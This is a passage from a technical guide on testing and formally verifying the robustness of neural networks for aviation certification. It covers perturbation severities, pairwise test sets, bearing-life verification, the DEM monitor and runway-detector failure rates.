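| Kaldi and Wav2Vec speech models, 3,595 recordings | Faster speech | 0 to 9, 5% shorter per step | Both fairly good up to 5; Kaldi then worsens faster |
| Kaldi, recordings with three accents | Accent, then faster speech as well | Speed 1 to 9 | 88% to 91% word error before any change of speed |
| Crater classifier, 1,228 pictures | Bright streak from radiation | Up to 15 or up to 255 grey levels | Stable on 99.8% or 50.3% of pictures |
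| Same | Halo from stray light | Up to 1 or up to 10 grey levels | Stable on 83.6% or 33.4% of pictures |

The metric for the damage detector is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and penalises both missed damage and false alarms. For speech, it is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. For the craters, the researchers used formal proof, which covers every value in a range at once, and counted the pictures for which the tool proved that the answer would not change.

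The motion-blur results are hard to interpret because the steps are so large. A dent usually fills a box 40 to 50 pixels wide, so at severity 5 the blur is about as long as the dent. Even severity 1 smears the dent over a fifth to a quarter of its width. A detector that fails this test could still be adequate for an inspector who holds the camera steady. In EASA's conference slides, the operational design domain (ODD) requires "acceptable lighting and blur conditions", so a tester can't tell which of the ten severities lie inside it. The researchers also give no pass mark for any severity.

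In the accent tests, the Kaldi model got about nine words in ten wrong before the recordings were speeded up. For the Swiss-French speakers, the error rate then reached 100% at the first step, which the researchers describe as high sensitivity to noise. For the German speakers, the error rate barely changed up to severity 4. Neither result is good evidence about robustness, because the model had almost no accuracy left to lose. A tester should check that a model passes its nominal test on a group of inputs before perturbing them.

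The crater tests are the most useful of the three because their disturbances come from the lander's surroundings. When the researchers let every pixel vary by up to two grey levels, the tool confirmed only 5% to 12% of pictures, depending on the approximation. When they confined the disturbance to the line of a radiation streak, it still confirmed 50% of pictures at full brightness. That average combines 68% for one class with 25% for the other, so a tester should report each class separately.

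For ACAS Xu, the researchers applied no disturbance. The networks have a few numerical inputs with fixed limits, and formal tools can examine the whole domain, including its edges. This analysis covers the network's output for every possible input, but not errors in the inputs themselves. If a sensor measures the intruder's distance incorrectly, the network's output may be correct for the measured distance but wrong for the actual encounter.

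### From a physical cause to a severity

A tester can avoid an arbitrary scale of 0 to 9 by starting from what disturbs the sensor. The runway camera from earlier examples can illustrate this, with invented figures.

The tester first lists the parameters of the ODD and the ways the camera can go wrong. EASA's MLEAP report has a useful starting list for cameras: thermal and electromagnetic noise, blur from movement or wrong focus, missing pixels or lines, changes in brightness, and fog, snow, rain or dirt. Suppose the tester begins with blur, low light and rain. Each has a physical cause that determines how the picture changes.

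Blur comes from movement while the shutter is open. When the aircraft pitches, the length of the blur in pixels is roughly

b = f × ω × t

where f is the focal length in pixels, ω the pitch rate in radians per second and t the exposure time in seconds. With f = 2,000, a pitch rate of 3 degrees per second and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is about one pixel long. At 6 degrees per second and 20 milliseconds, it is about four.

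Low light makes a picture noisier relative to its signal, as well as darker. Light arrives in separate photons, and a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore also √N, so a pixel that receives a hundredth of the light has a tenth of the ratio. Dividing the pixel values of a daylight picture by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a test that simulates low light this way is too easy.

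Rain reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones. Under the usual definition of visibility V, an object at distance d keeps about e^(−3d/V) of its contrast. A runway one kilometre away keeps 74% of its contrast when visibility is 10 kilometres, but only 22% when it is 2 kilometres. The formula doesn't cover the separate effect of drops on the lens.

The tester then takes the ranges from measurements, such as pitch rates recorded on real approaches, light readings at dusk and airport visibility reports. The tester sets the highest severity at the limit of the operational design domain (ODD).

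| Severity | Blur | Signal-to-noise ratio | Visibility in rain, and contrast left at 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 | No rain, 100% |
| 1 | 0.35 pixels | 50 | 10 km, 74% |
| 2 | 1 pixel | 20 | 5 km, 55% |
| 3 | 4 pixels | 10 | 2 km, 22% |

### Sixteen combinations or all 64

Three disturbances at four severities each, including none, give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. One is the clean picture, 9 have a single disturbance, 27 have two and 27 have all three. Pairwise coverage requires every severity of one disturbance to occur with every severity of each of the others. Blur and light alone form 16 pairs, and each test covers only one of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. The following set shows that 16 are enough. The cells give the severity of rain.

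| | Light 0 | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blur 0** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Blur 1** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Blur 2** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Blur 3** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each rain severity occurs once in every row and once in every column, so no pair is missing. The set includes the clean picture and the worst combination but no case with a single disturbance. If the model fails with blur at 2 and rain at 1, the tester can't tell which of them caused the failure. Adding the nine cases with a single disturbance solves this and brings the total to 25. Like any pairwise set, the 16 cases can still miss a failure that occurs only with all three disturbances.

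For this camera, pairwise selection saves little time if the tester creates the disturbances on a computer. With 300 pictures for each combination and ten pictures a second, all 64 combinations take 32 minutes, so the tester might as well run them all. Pairwise selection makes sense with eight disturbances, which would give 65,536 combinations and take about 23 days to compute. It also makes sense when each combination requires a real flight, because the tester can't arrange 64 different weather conditions.

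Some pairs can't occur. The strongest blur in the example needs a long exposure, and a camera with automatic exposure wouldn't use one in bright light. If the tester removes the case with blur 3 and light 0, the test set also loses two other pairs, blur 3 with rain 2 and light 0 with rain 2. Two replacement cases restore them, bringing the total to 17 cases.

The order in which the tester applies the disturbances also matters. Rain affects the light before it reaches the camera, movement blurs the image during the exposure, and noise arises in the sensor. If the tester adds noise before blur, the blur smooths the noise away.

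### Checking the label and setting the pass mark

A perturbation can make the original label wrong. If the tester rotates a picture, the label has to rotate too. A motion blur that smears the image in only one direction moves the middle of the runway by half the length of the blur. In the heaviest rain, the runway may disappear from the picture, and the system should then report that it has no answer. In a set of heartbeat recordings, the MLEAP researchers also found that several recordings whose classification changed under small perturbations had been labelled incorrectly from the start.

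EASA's report describes a common way to deal with unrealistic pictures. Testers plot performance against severity, and where performance is inadequate, an expert judges whether examples are still realistic. This risks bias, because the expert examines only the severities at which the model failed and knows that calling them unrealistic will remove the failures. It is safer for the expert to review samples from every severity before the model is tested.

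The pass mark must also be set before testing, and it should be an absolute level. The report's statistical approach counts a system as robust if its performance drops little between the reference data and the disturbed data. By that measure, the speech model could count as robust to German accents, since its error rate rose only from 91% to 97%. For the runway camera, the requirement might be a correct position in 99% of pictures for every combination inside the ODD. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 independent pictures without a failure for each combination. An average over all the combinations would have to be weighted by how often each one occurs in service.

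### What each way of choosing cases misses

The procedure above chooses cases from physical causes. Its results are easy to explain to an inspector because each severity level corresponds to something that happens to the camera. But it covers only the causes that somebody listed, so no test will include glare from a wet runway, for example, if nobody thought of it.

Statistical selection draws cases at random, either from recorded operation or from a distribution of noise. Unlike the other two methods, it gives failure rates, and recorded data can include causes that nobody listed. It is poor at finding rare events and particular patterns of noise. If each pixel in a 50-by-50 grey patch can go down one level, stay the same or go up one level, there are 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible patches, or about 10¹¹⁹³. If only a few of these are harmful, even a million random samples will almost certainly miss them.

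Search-based selection looks for failures directly. The MLEAP researchers describe DeepXplore, a program that searches for inputs on which several networks disagree. Nobody has to label these inputs, since at least one of the networks must be wrong. DeepXplore also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. A related program, DeepTest, tries to activate such neurons with realistic changes such as fog and altered contrast. A search for disagreement misses any mistake that all the networks share, such as overlooking a sign in thick fog. Searches can also produce pictures that no camera would take.

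| Selection | Main strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical causes | Realistic cases with meaningful severities | Causes that nobody listed, and harmful patterns within a listed one |
| Statistical sampling | Failure rates | Rare conditions and rare patterns of noise |
| Search | Failures that sampling rarely finds | Failures outside its limits or common to all the networks it compares |

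Accents are an example of a limit common to all three. A computer can speed up a recording, but the researchers could not generate a new accent from existing recordings and had to look for other speakers. For this kind of variation, the choice of test cases depends mostly on what data someone can collect.

### The methods in ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC uses "robustness" for both ordinary and adverse inputs, as Galibert and colleagues explain, whereas EASA calls the property "stability" when the inputs are ordinary. Part 1, a technical report, describes six steps. The team states its robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them for the people who must decide, and decides whether the model has met the goals. If it hasn't, the team returns to an earlier step, where it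 may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. Returning to earlier steps makes sense during development, but in certification a team could do so to replace a metric its model has failed, so the applicant should keep the failed result on record.

Part 1 distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. Statistical methods calculate metrics on chosen data, as in the blur tests. They are easy to apply and widely available, but their results don't guarantee how a model will behave on inputs outside the sample. Formal methods cover every input within a stated range, which is often a small range around one picture. For a version of the damage detector with more than 21 million parameters, the formal verification tool confirmed that detections stayed stable when pixels around the damage changed by one level. For larger changes, its approximations were too loose to give a meaningful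 result.

Empirical methods rely on human judgement and include field trials, benchmarks and tests in which people decide afterwards whether an output was acceptable. They suit cases that are hard to describe with numbers. For a system that detects people on roads, the researchers suggest testing with pedestrians behind vehicles or in Halloween costumes. Empirical methods give lower confidence, and the researchers would consider them for low-criticality applications.

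The researchers recommend formal methods for LM-12, over the ordinary part of the ODD. For LM-13, they recommend statistical methods near the limits of the ODD and empirical methods for dangerous scenes that only an expert would think of. This division is reasonable, but one of the partners, Numalis, had an interest in it. Numalis makes Saimple, the formal tool used in several of the experiments and the only one the report names as an industry-grade solution. It also edits the ISO/IEC 24029 documents.

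Part 2 of the series covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still in preparation when MLEAP ended, so the researchers had no finished standard for the kind of test they used most under LM-13.

### When robustness costs nominal accuracy

A developer whose model fails on blurred pictures will usually add blurred pictures to the training data. This is called augmentation, and it can improve or worsen the model's performance on ordinary pictures. The MLEAP researchers tried it on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training pictures of clothing, by adding copies rotated by up to 10 degrees. With fewer than 40,000 copies, the model did better on both the unchanged test set and slightly rotated or shifted pictures. Performance got worse when the copies outnumbered the originals.

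The gain was also narrow. According to EASA's slides, augmentation made little difference to how well the model withstood Gaussian noise. Training a model on one disturbance is therefore poor evidence that it will withstand another. The damage detector's performance seems to have suffered when artificial pictures outnumbered real ones. The researchers had made 5 copies of each dent picture and 20 of each lightning-strike picture.

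The cost function may partly explain this, because it averages the error over all the training pictures. With 40,000 copies of clothing pictures, the originals have 60% of the weight. With 20 copies of each original, the originals have less than 5%, so training mostly rewards doing well on the copies. This matters little if the copies resemble real pictures. The researchers warn that other kinds of augmentation could give different results. Two data sets are also too few for a general rule about the right number of copies.

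Robustness doesn't have to reduce nominal accuracy. A large enough network can learn to tell rainy pictures from clear ones and use different features in each. With enough data for both, it can become more accurate in rain without becoming less accurate in clear weather. With little data, augmentation may even improve accuracy in both conditions, because it keeps the model from memorising details of individual pictures.

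No training method or larger network can avoid the conflict when the model must be stable over too wide a range. Suppose two clean pictures show runways whose correct positions differ by 40 metres, and the pictures differ by less than 2δ. A third picture halfway between them is then within δ of both. If a change smaller than δ may move the output by at most 5 metres, the model's outputs for the two clean pictures can differ by at most 10 metres. The correct positions differ by 40 metres, so at least one output must be wrong by at least 15 metres.

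A developer can avoid it by choosing a smaller δ, if the camera's real noise is small enough. This is another reason to measure severities. An applicant who doubles the measured noise as a safety margin may force the model to ignore differences it needs in clear weather. If pictures with different correct answers are closer together than the real noise, the camera doesn't provide enough information, and the applicant needs a better sensor or a looser requirement.

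### Why both sets of tests need repeating

Retraining to fix a failure in rain can also change a model's results in clear weather. The MLEAP experiments on LM-11, which concerns the stability of training, show how large such changes can be. The heartbeat classifier's training set had 50,000 recordings in each class. When the researchers removed one recording from each class and retrained the model, its accuracy on the test set varied by around 10%. Random differences between training runs may account for part of this, but they also occur when a developer retrains a model to fix a failure.

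In the crater experiment, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers had removed about 10% of the training pictures, then recovered when they had removed 12%. The pictures whose removal caused the fall mostly showed craters from directly above, while those removed next showed them at a shallow angle. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the two views as separate groups, and that the balance between them mattered. Adding pictures of foggy runways to a training set can upset the balance between groups in the same way, and accuracy may then fall on a group of clear pictures that nobody had counted separately.

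EASA's report therefore recommends repeating the whole development process after retraining, including the checks on data, generalisation and robustness. Tests that only run the model are quick. At ten pictures a second, testing all 16 combinations with 300 pictures each takes eight minutes in total. Formal checks are much slower. Each check of the damage detector took about half an hour on the project's server, so 4,800 of them would take about 100 days on one machine. A developer could run the ordinary tests on every version and save the formal ones for versions that might go to the authority.

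MLEAP's evidence on the damage detector comes from two versions of the model. To speed up the formal analysis, the researchers replaced the network's activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input, and retrained the network. On a small test set, average precision rose from 52% to 80% for one class of dent and fell from 67% to 15% for the other. The researchers ran the formal stability checks on the new version but the blur, noise and brightness tests on the old one. This was acceptable for research into methods, but an applicant would need nominal, stability and robustness results from the same version.

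## Proof and sampling for a remaining-useful-life estimator

MLEAP's formal checks followed a smaller project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), in which EASA worked with Collins Aerospace. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarizes the results, which the partners published in April 2023. Their example was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment.

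Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate. If it is too high, they may leave a worn bearing in the aircraft, and if it is too low, they replace a good one.

### The bearing estimator and its requirements

The network's main input is a window of condition indicators, numbers that show how worn the bearing is and how the wear has changed over time. Other inputs can describe the phase of flight, the mission and the environment, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The network outputs a single number, the bearing's remaining useful life.

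Collins had already given tool developers three versions of the network, along with three kinds of property. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the networks as convolutional, which means they slide small filters along their input. They differ in the number of filters and the size of the input.

| Property | Requirement in words | Range in the benchmark |
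|---|---|---|
| Stability (Collins calls it robustness here) | Disturbed readings change the estimate only by an acceptable amount | 2 to 16 inputs, changed by 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | Readings that move steadily towards more wear do not raise the estimate | Shifts of 5% to 20% |
| If-then | When the inputs are in given ranges, the estimate is in an expected range | Set for each property |

The first two properties can conflict, much as stability and accuracy can for the runway camera. A 20% rise in an indicator may come from sensor noise, which should hardly affect the estimate, or from real wear, which should lower it.

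Ideally, these properties would hold for every possible window of readings. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, checked them only around the points of the test data set. They wrote the properties as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verification tool. Their method first uses abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler, larger one. If the larger set meets the requirement, the property holds. The method then uses falsification, which runs the network on many inputs to look for one that breaks the requirement, called a counterexample.

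Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. EASA also counts the demonstration as concrete evidence, but its summary gives neither run times nor the number of properties proved, refuted or left undecided. The summary is therefore good evidence that formal methods can work on such an estimator, but it doesn't show how often they do. Collins also had an interest in a good result, since Cofer lists "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the project's goals.

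### Local stability worked by hand

Local stability applies EASA's stability formula around one fixed input x:

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the largest change in any single input variable, so the points within distance δ of x form a box. The output at every point in the box must be within ε of the output at x.

*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) uses separate upper and lower limits on the output instead of a single ε. This would suit the bearing, because overestimating its remaining life by 30 hours is more dangerous than underestimating it by the same amount.

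Take an invented network with two inputs, a vibration reading x₁ and a temperature reading x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 10. It has two hidden neurons and gives the remaining life in hours:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

f(x) = 200 − 10h₁ − 5h₂

At x = (4, 2), the neurons are h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 2, and the estimate is 200 − 60 − 10 = 130 hours. If δ is 0.5, vibration can range from 3.5 to 4.5 and temperature from 1.5 to 2.5, so h₁ is between 5 and 7 and h₂ is between 1 and 3.

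A quick check combines the extremes of h₁ and h₂. The lowest estimate is 200 − 70 − 15 = 115 hours and the highest is 200 − 50 − 5 = 145, so the output changes by at most 15. But these extremes can't occur together, because h₁ reaches 7 only when the temperature reading is 2.5, and h₂ reaches 3 only when it is 1.5.

Both neurons stay positive throughout the box, so the network simplifies there to f(x) = 200 − 15x₁ − 5x₂. The largest change is therefore exactly 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 10 hours.

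| Permitted change ε | Quick check | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | Proved | Proved |
| 12 hours | Undecided | Proved |
| 8 hours | Undecided | Refuted: (4.5, 2.5) gives 120 hours |

Falsification would settle the last row, because a program that tries (4.5, 2.5) finds the counterexample. No counterexample exists for the middle row, so falsification can't settle it. Using quick bounds and falsification together can still leave a true property undecided.

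The exact check gets harder when a neuron can be zero in one part of the box and positive in another. A verifier then splits the problem into two cases for each such neuron, so *n* of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Verification is NP-complete, according to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. General-purpose solvers could not verify an aircraft collision-avoidance network in four hours, and researchers had to write specialised ones.

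### A thousand passes and one failing corner

Suppose we add a third neuron to the bearing network, h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 6.98), and subtract 1,000h₃ from the output. The neuron is zero in nearly all of the box, so the estimate there is the same as before. At the corner (4.5, 2.5), however, h₃ is 0.02 and the estimate drops to 100 hours, 30 below the original 130.

With ε at 12 hours, the failing inputs form a triangle in that corner, covering about 0.016% of the box. A test of 1,000 random perturbations has an 85% chance of missing it. A verifier that splits the box where the third neuron becomes positive will always find it.

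If 1,000 sampled points all pass, they show with 95% confidence that less than 0.3% of the box fails, while a proof shows that none of it does. A counterexample, like any adversarial case, doesn't show how often the failure would occur in service.

A tester could try all four combinations of minimum and maximum values for two inputs, but the 16 disturbed inputs of the Collins benchmark have 65,536 such combinations, and a failing region may not include any of them. A search program might still find the region by repeatedly adjusting the inputs to lower the output, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

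### What a proof leaves open

If a developer mistakenly writes 270 instead of 200 in the formula for the bearing network, every estimate rises by 70 hours, but the differences between estimates stay the same. All the stability and monotonicity proofs therefore still hold, although staff would leave bearings in service 70 hours too long. An if-then property would catch the mistake only if its expected range was narrow enough.

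Engineers can find such errors only by comparing estimates with bearings whose true remaining life they know, which is a nominal test. The proof then extends the result of that test. If the true life is y, then

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y|

If the estimate at the recorded point is off by 6 hours and the proof limits the change in the estimate to 10 hours, the error is at most 16 hours anywhere in the box. This assumes that the disturbance is noise and does not change the true remaining life.

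A proof also covers only the chosen boxes. Kirov and colleagues leave to later work whether checking the test points is an adequate substitute for checking the whole domain, and how large the error from this shortcut can be. Covering the whole domain with boxes would be as impractical as the cruise-level grid with ten inputs. Readings that a proof doesn't disturb keep their recorded values, so a proof for 16 noisy inputs doesn't cover noise on a longer window.

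Rounding in the installed network can also cause problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while computers round after each step. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

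This affected the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the limits exactly. If its output missed the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on very close cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

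An applicant can allow for rounding by proving a limit tighter than the requirement by twice the largest rounding error. The applicant can instead verify the floating-point program itself, which is the subject of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

The verifier may also contain mistakes. The competition's rules deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. ACT, one of the entrants, compares its calculated bounds with sampled runs to catch errors in its code. An applicant who relies on a proof would need similar evidence that the verifier works correctly.

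### What newer verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate bounds, much as in the quick check above but with tighter approximations. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It accepts convolutional and recurrent networks as well as transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Its team entered every benchmark, including those with a large image classifier (VGG-16) and a vision transformer.

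A verification tool can accept a large network as input much more easily than it can prove something useful about it. The tool can run out of time or, as with MLEAP's damage detector, prove stability only for very small disturbances. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. Cofer regards vision networks as the hardest to verify because of both their size and their requirements. A tool can use a constraint such as "temperature between 1.5 and 2.5", but nobody knows how to write "a picture of a runway" as a constraint on pixels.

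*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) covers noisy time-series data from sensors, of the kind used to estimate remaining life or battery charge. Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every output the network can give for a set of inputs. An engineer can then compare this set with the permitted range.

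VNN-LIB 2.0 is a new version of the language in which engineers write properties for these tools. The first version couldn't describe a property that used the same network twice. The new one can declare several networks, so an engineer should be able to ask whether any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in the operational design domain (ODD), give outputs more than ε apart. Kirov and colleagues replaced this global property with local ones. An engineer could also declare the trained and installed models together and ask whether their outputs ever differ by more than a set amount. Such properties are harder for the tools to check because they involve more variables.

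Global checks are already possible for small networks. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* shows how to check the global robustness of all 45 networks in the drone version of ACAS X. The example then tests the networks in a model of the whole system, using simulated encounters. Simulation is necessary because each advisory affects where the aircraft will be when the network gives the next one.

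### Sampling around each output

When a network is too large to verify, a developer can fall back on sampling. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, propose a monitor that judges each output of a classifier as it appears, rather than the network as a whole. It treats the network as a black box, so the size and structure don't matter. (DEM stands for DNN Enable Monitor, and DNN for deep neural network.)

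DEM makes 1,000 copies of the picture that the classifier has labelled and randomly changes the pixels of each copy within a set limit. It counts how many copies get the same label as the original. If the count is above a threshold, DEM accepts the label. Otherwise, it flags the picture for a person to examine. The reasoning is that an adversarial picture usually lies in a small region of wrongly labelled inputs, so most of its neighbours get a different label. The same count could work for the bearing estimator if a match meant an estimate within ε hours of the original estimate.

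Katz and colleagues calibrated the limit and the threshold on pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and on adversarial versions of them. They made the adversarial versions with PGD, a standard attack program, changing the pixels by up to 0.5%. For each class of picture, they tried 150 limits from 0.1% to 15% with every possible threshold and kept the pair that best separated genuine pictures from adversarial ones, giving 70% of the weight to catching the adversarial ones.

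DEM was tested on two networks, ResNet and VGG-16, which sort small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. It was compared with LID, an earlier detector that examines neuron activity. The averages below are calculated from the results for each class, weighted by the number of pictures.

| | ResNet, DEM | ResNet, LID | VGG-16, DEM | VGG-16, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pictures accepted | 74% | 79% | 74% | 88% |
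| Adversarial pictures flagged | 93% | 48% | 91% | 36% |

DEM is clearly better at catching adversarial pictures, but it flags about a quarter of the genuine ones. Katz and colleagues call LID's advantage on genuine pictures slight, which is fair for ResNet but not for VGG-16. Results also vary widely by class. With ResNet, DEM accepted 99% of genuine frogs and flagged 99% of adversarial ones, but accepted only 51% of genuine cats.

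A second version of DEM has two thresholds and puts the pictures that fall between them into an "unknown" group, so a person has to examine only those. The researchers set a minimum precision of 85% for pictures that DEM calls genuine and 80% for those it calls adversarial. DEM reached the minimum in 27 of 40 results.

The precision formula gives genuine and adversarial pictures equal weight, but adversarial pictures should be much rarer in service. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is adversarial and the first version of DEM performs as it did with ResNet. It would flag about 260,000 genuine pictures and 930 adversarial ones in every million. A person would have to examine about 280 flagged pictures to find each adversarial one, which nobody could keep doing in a cockpit.

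The researchers concede that their overall results don't meet aerospace certification standards, but they believe the results for the best classes do. That belief is hard to support. Even for frogs, the classifier gets about one adversarial picture in 100 wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often such pictures occur and what happens after an error.

Any sampling method can miss rare failures, as the bearing network's failing corner shows. Katz and colleagues defend sampling on the grounds that aviation doesn't demand the complete absence of failures. In their view, a system can be robust enough even if harmful inputs exist, as long as they are sufficiently unlikely.

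The reply is right in principle, but 1,000 samples are far too few to demonstrate the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that applies to catastrophic failures. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one perturbation in a billion fails would take about three billion samples without a failure. The result would still be the share of random perturbations that fail rather than a failure rate per flight hour.

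DEM has a better defence because it samples around the actual input. Suppose the bearing's readings are (4.5, 2.5), in the failing corner. When a monitor samples a box of the same size around that point, about 98% of the neighbours give an estimate more than 12 hours away from the network's answer. The monitor would therefore detect the problem immediately, whereas a test around (4, 2) would probably miss the corner.

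This defence works only while the region of wrong answers is small. An attacker who knows about DEM could look for pictures whose neighbours are wrong in the same way, and the researchers tested only one kind of attack. DEM will also accept an ordinary mistake, such as labelling a cat as a dog, if the network gives nearly all the altered copies the same wrong label. The researchers removed the original test pictures that the networks mislabelled, about 12% for ResNet and about 16% for VGG-16, before they tested DEM.

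## From test results to a failure probability for vision-based landing

To estimate how often a model will fail in service, a tester has to know how often each kind of input occurs there. Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, published a way to calculate a failure rate for a neural network that finds runways. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) sets out the certification argument, and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm behind it. At the time, Xwing was using the work to supplement its FAA certification, but neither paper mentions an FAA decision.

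### Xwing's runway detector

Xwing's landing system estimates the aircraft's position from camera pictures. It works alongside satellite navigation and the radio-based instrument landing system (ILS). A neural network locates the runway's four corners in each picture. Conventional software follows the corners from picture to picture and calculates the aircraft's position from them. A health monitor then checks, for example, that the corners form a plausible runway and that the position hasn't suddenly jumped.

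In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues class a missed runway as a major failure, with DAL C and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Moss and colleagues also define failure as a missed runway, so the estimated failure rate doesn't cover cases where the network detects the runway but locates it incorrectly. Such an error could contribute to a wrong aircraft position, for which Durand and colleagues set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach.

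A separate team keeps a certification set of 3,488 real pictures from nine flights, which the developers never see. No landing has pictures in both this set and the training set, but the developers deliberately train on the runways of all 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline serves. This is reasonable if the operational design domain (ODD) contains only those airports, but the test results are little evidence of how the model would perform at a new one. Durand and colleagues publish no results for the certification set and base their failure estimate on simulated pictures.

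### Turning a search for failures into a rate

Moss and colleagues describe each simulated image by its angle of descent and distance to the runway. They give each of these a probability distribution, and the two distributions together form the operational model. In this model, most approaches are close to the usual angle of 3 degrees, and short distances are more likely than long ones.

The algorithm builds a surrogate, a statistical approximation that needs little computation. The surrogate predicts where the network will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. In every round, the algorithm chooses three new combinations of angle and distance: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. A flight simulator renders an image for each combination, the network processes the images, and the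 algorithm updates the surrogate with the results.

After 333 rounds, the network had missed the runway in 571 of 999 pictures. That 57% is not its failure rate, because the algorithm was looking for failures. To obtain the rate, the researchers laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two parameters and calculated

P(fail) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the likelihood of point xᵢ in the operational model, and g(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure there and 0 otherwise. The result was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 0.58%. Random sampling from the operational model would have found only about six failures in 999 pictures. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1% of the true value.

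The runway estimate is less certain than those test problems suggest. It is based only on changes in angle and distance, so it doesn't measure how the network performs in fog, at night or at different airports. It also depends on the simulator's pictures resembling real ones. Moss and colleagues suggest checking this by flying some of the safer test points.

They also stress that the estimate depends heavily on the operational model. Yet Durand and colleagues report the same estimate, 5.8 × 10⁻³, with a different model and after only 33 rounds. About 18% of the pictures in their model come from more than 2 nautical miles away, compared with about 5% in the other model. The estimate in the longer run settled only after about 400 pictures, or more than 130 rounds. "33" may therefore be a misprint for 333, and at least one description of the operational model may also be wrong. An applicant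 would have to resolve these discrepancies before using the figure as evidence.

Durand and colleagues use the high estimate to illustrate what an applicant could do next. The applicant could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they say would meet the 10⁻⁴ limit, though they give no new estimate. The certification team could also tell the developers what kind of picture causes failures without sharing the pictures, to keep the test set independent.

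### From pictures to approaches and flight hours

The estimate of 0.58% applies to one picture and the limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to a whole approach, but Durand and colleagues compare them directly. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 1,200 during a two-minute approach, and the failure rate per approach depends on how failures cluster and how many the system can tolerate.

| Failures within an approach | Approaches with at least one missed picture | Approaches with 12 misses in a row |
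|---|---|---|
| Independent from picture to picture | 99.9% | About 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| The network misses either all the pictures or none | 0.58% | 0.58% |

Real approaches fall between these extremes. The tracking software can compensate for one missed picture, but an aircraft on an unusually steep approach may stay in a failure region for many pictures.

In the braking study, Pai derives a limit of 10% on missed signs per picture from the limit of 0.02% per flight. The system confirms a "No Entry" sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 successive pictures. At a 10% miss rate, if misses are independent, the network misses 7 or more of the 12 pictures only 0.005% of the time.

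Correlated misses can eliminate this margin. If visibility is poor for 5% of signs, and the network misses 60% of pictures of those signs and about 7.4% of pictures of the others, the average miss rate is still 10%. But the system fails to confirm 67% of the signs in poor visibility. These failures make up 3.3% of all signs, more than 160 times the limit.

A tester can avoid the conversion by testing each approach as a whole. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) does this for learned controllers in a simplified landing simulation. A landing succeeds only if position, speed, pitch and the contact of both landing legs are all within limits. Because each landing counts as one result, correlated failures within it don't distort the estimate. The disadvantage is that a two-minute approach yields one test result instead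 of 1,200.

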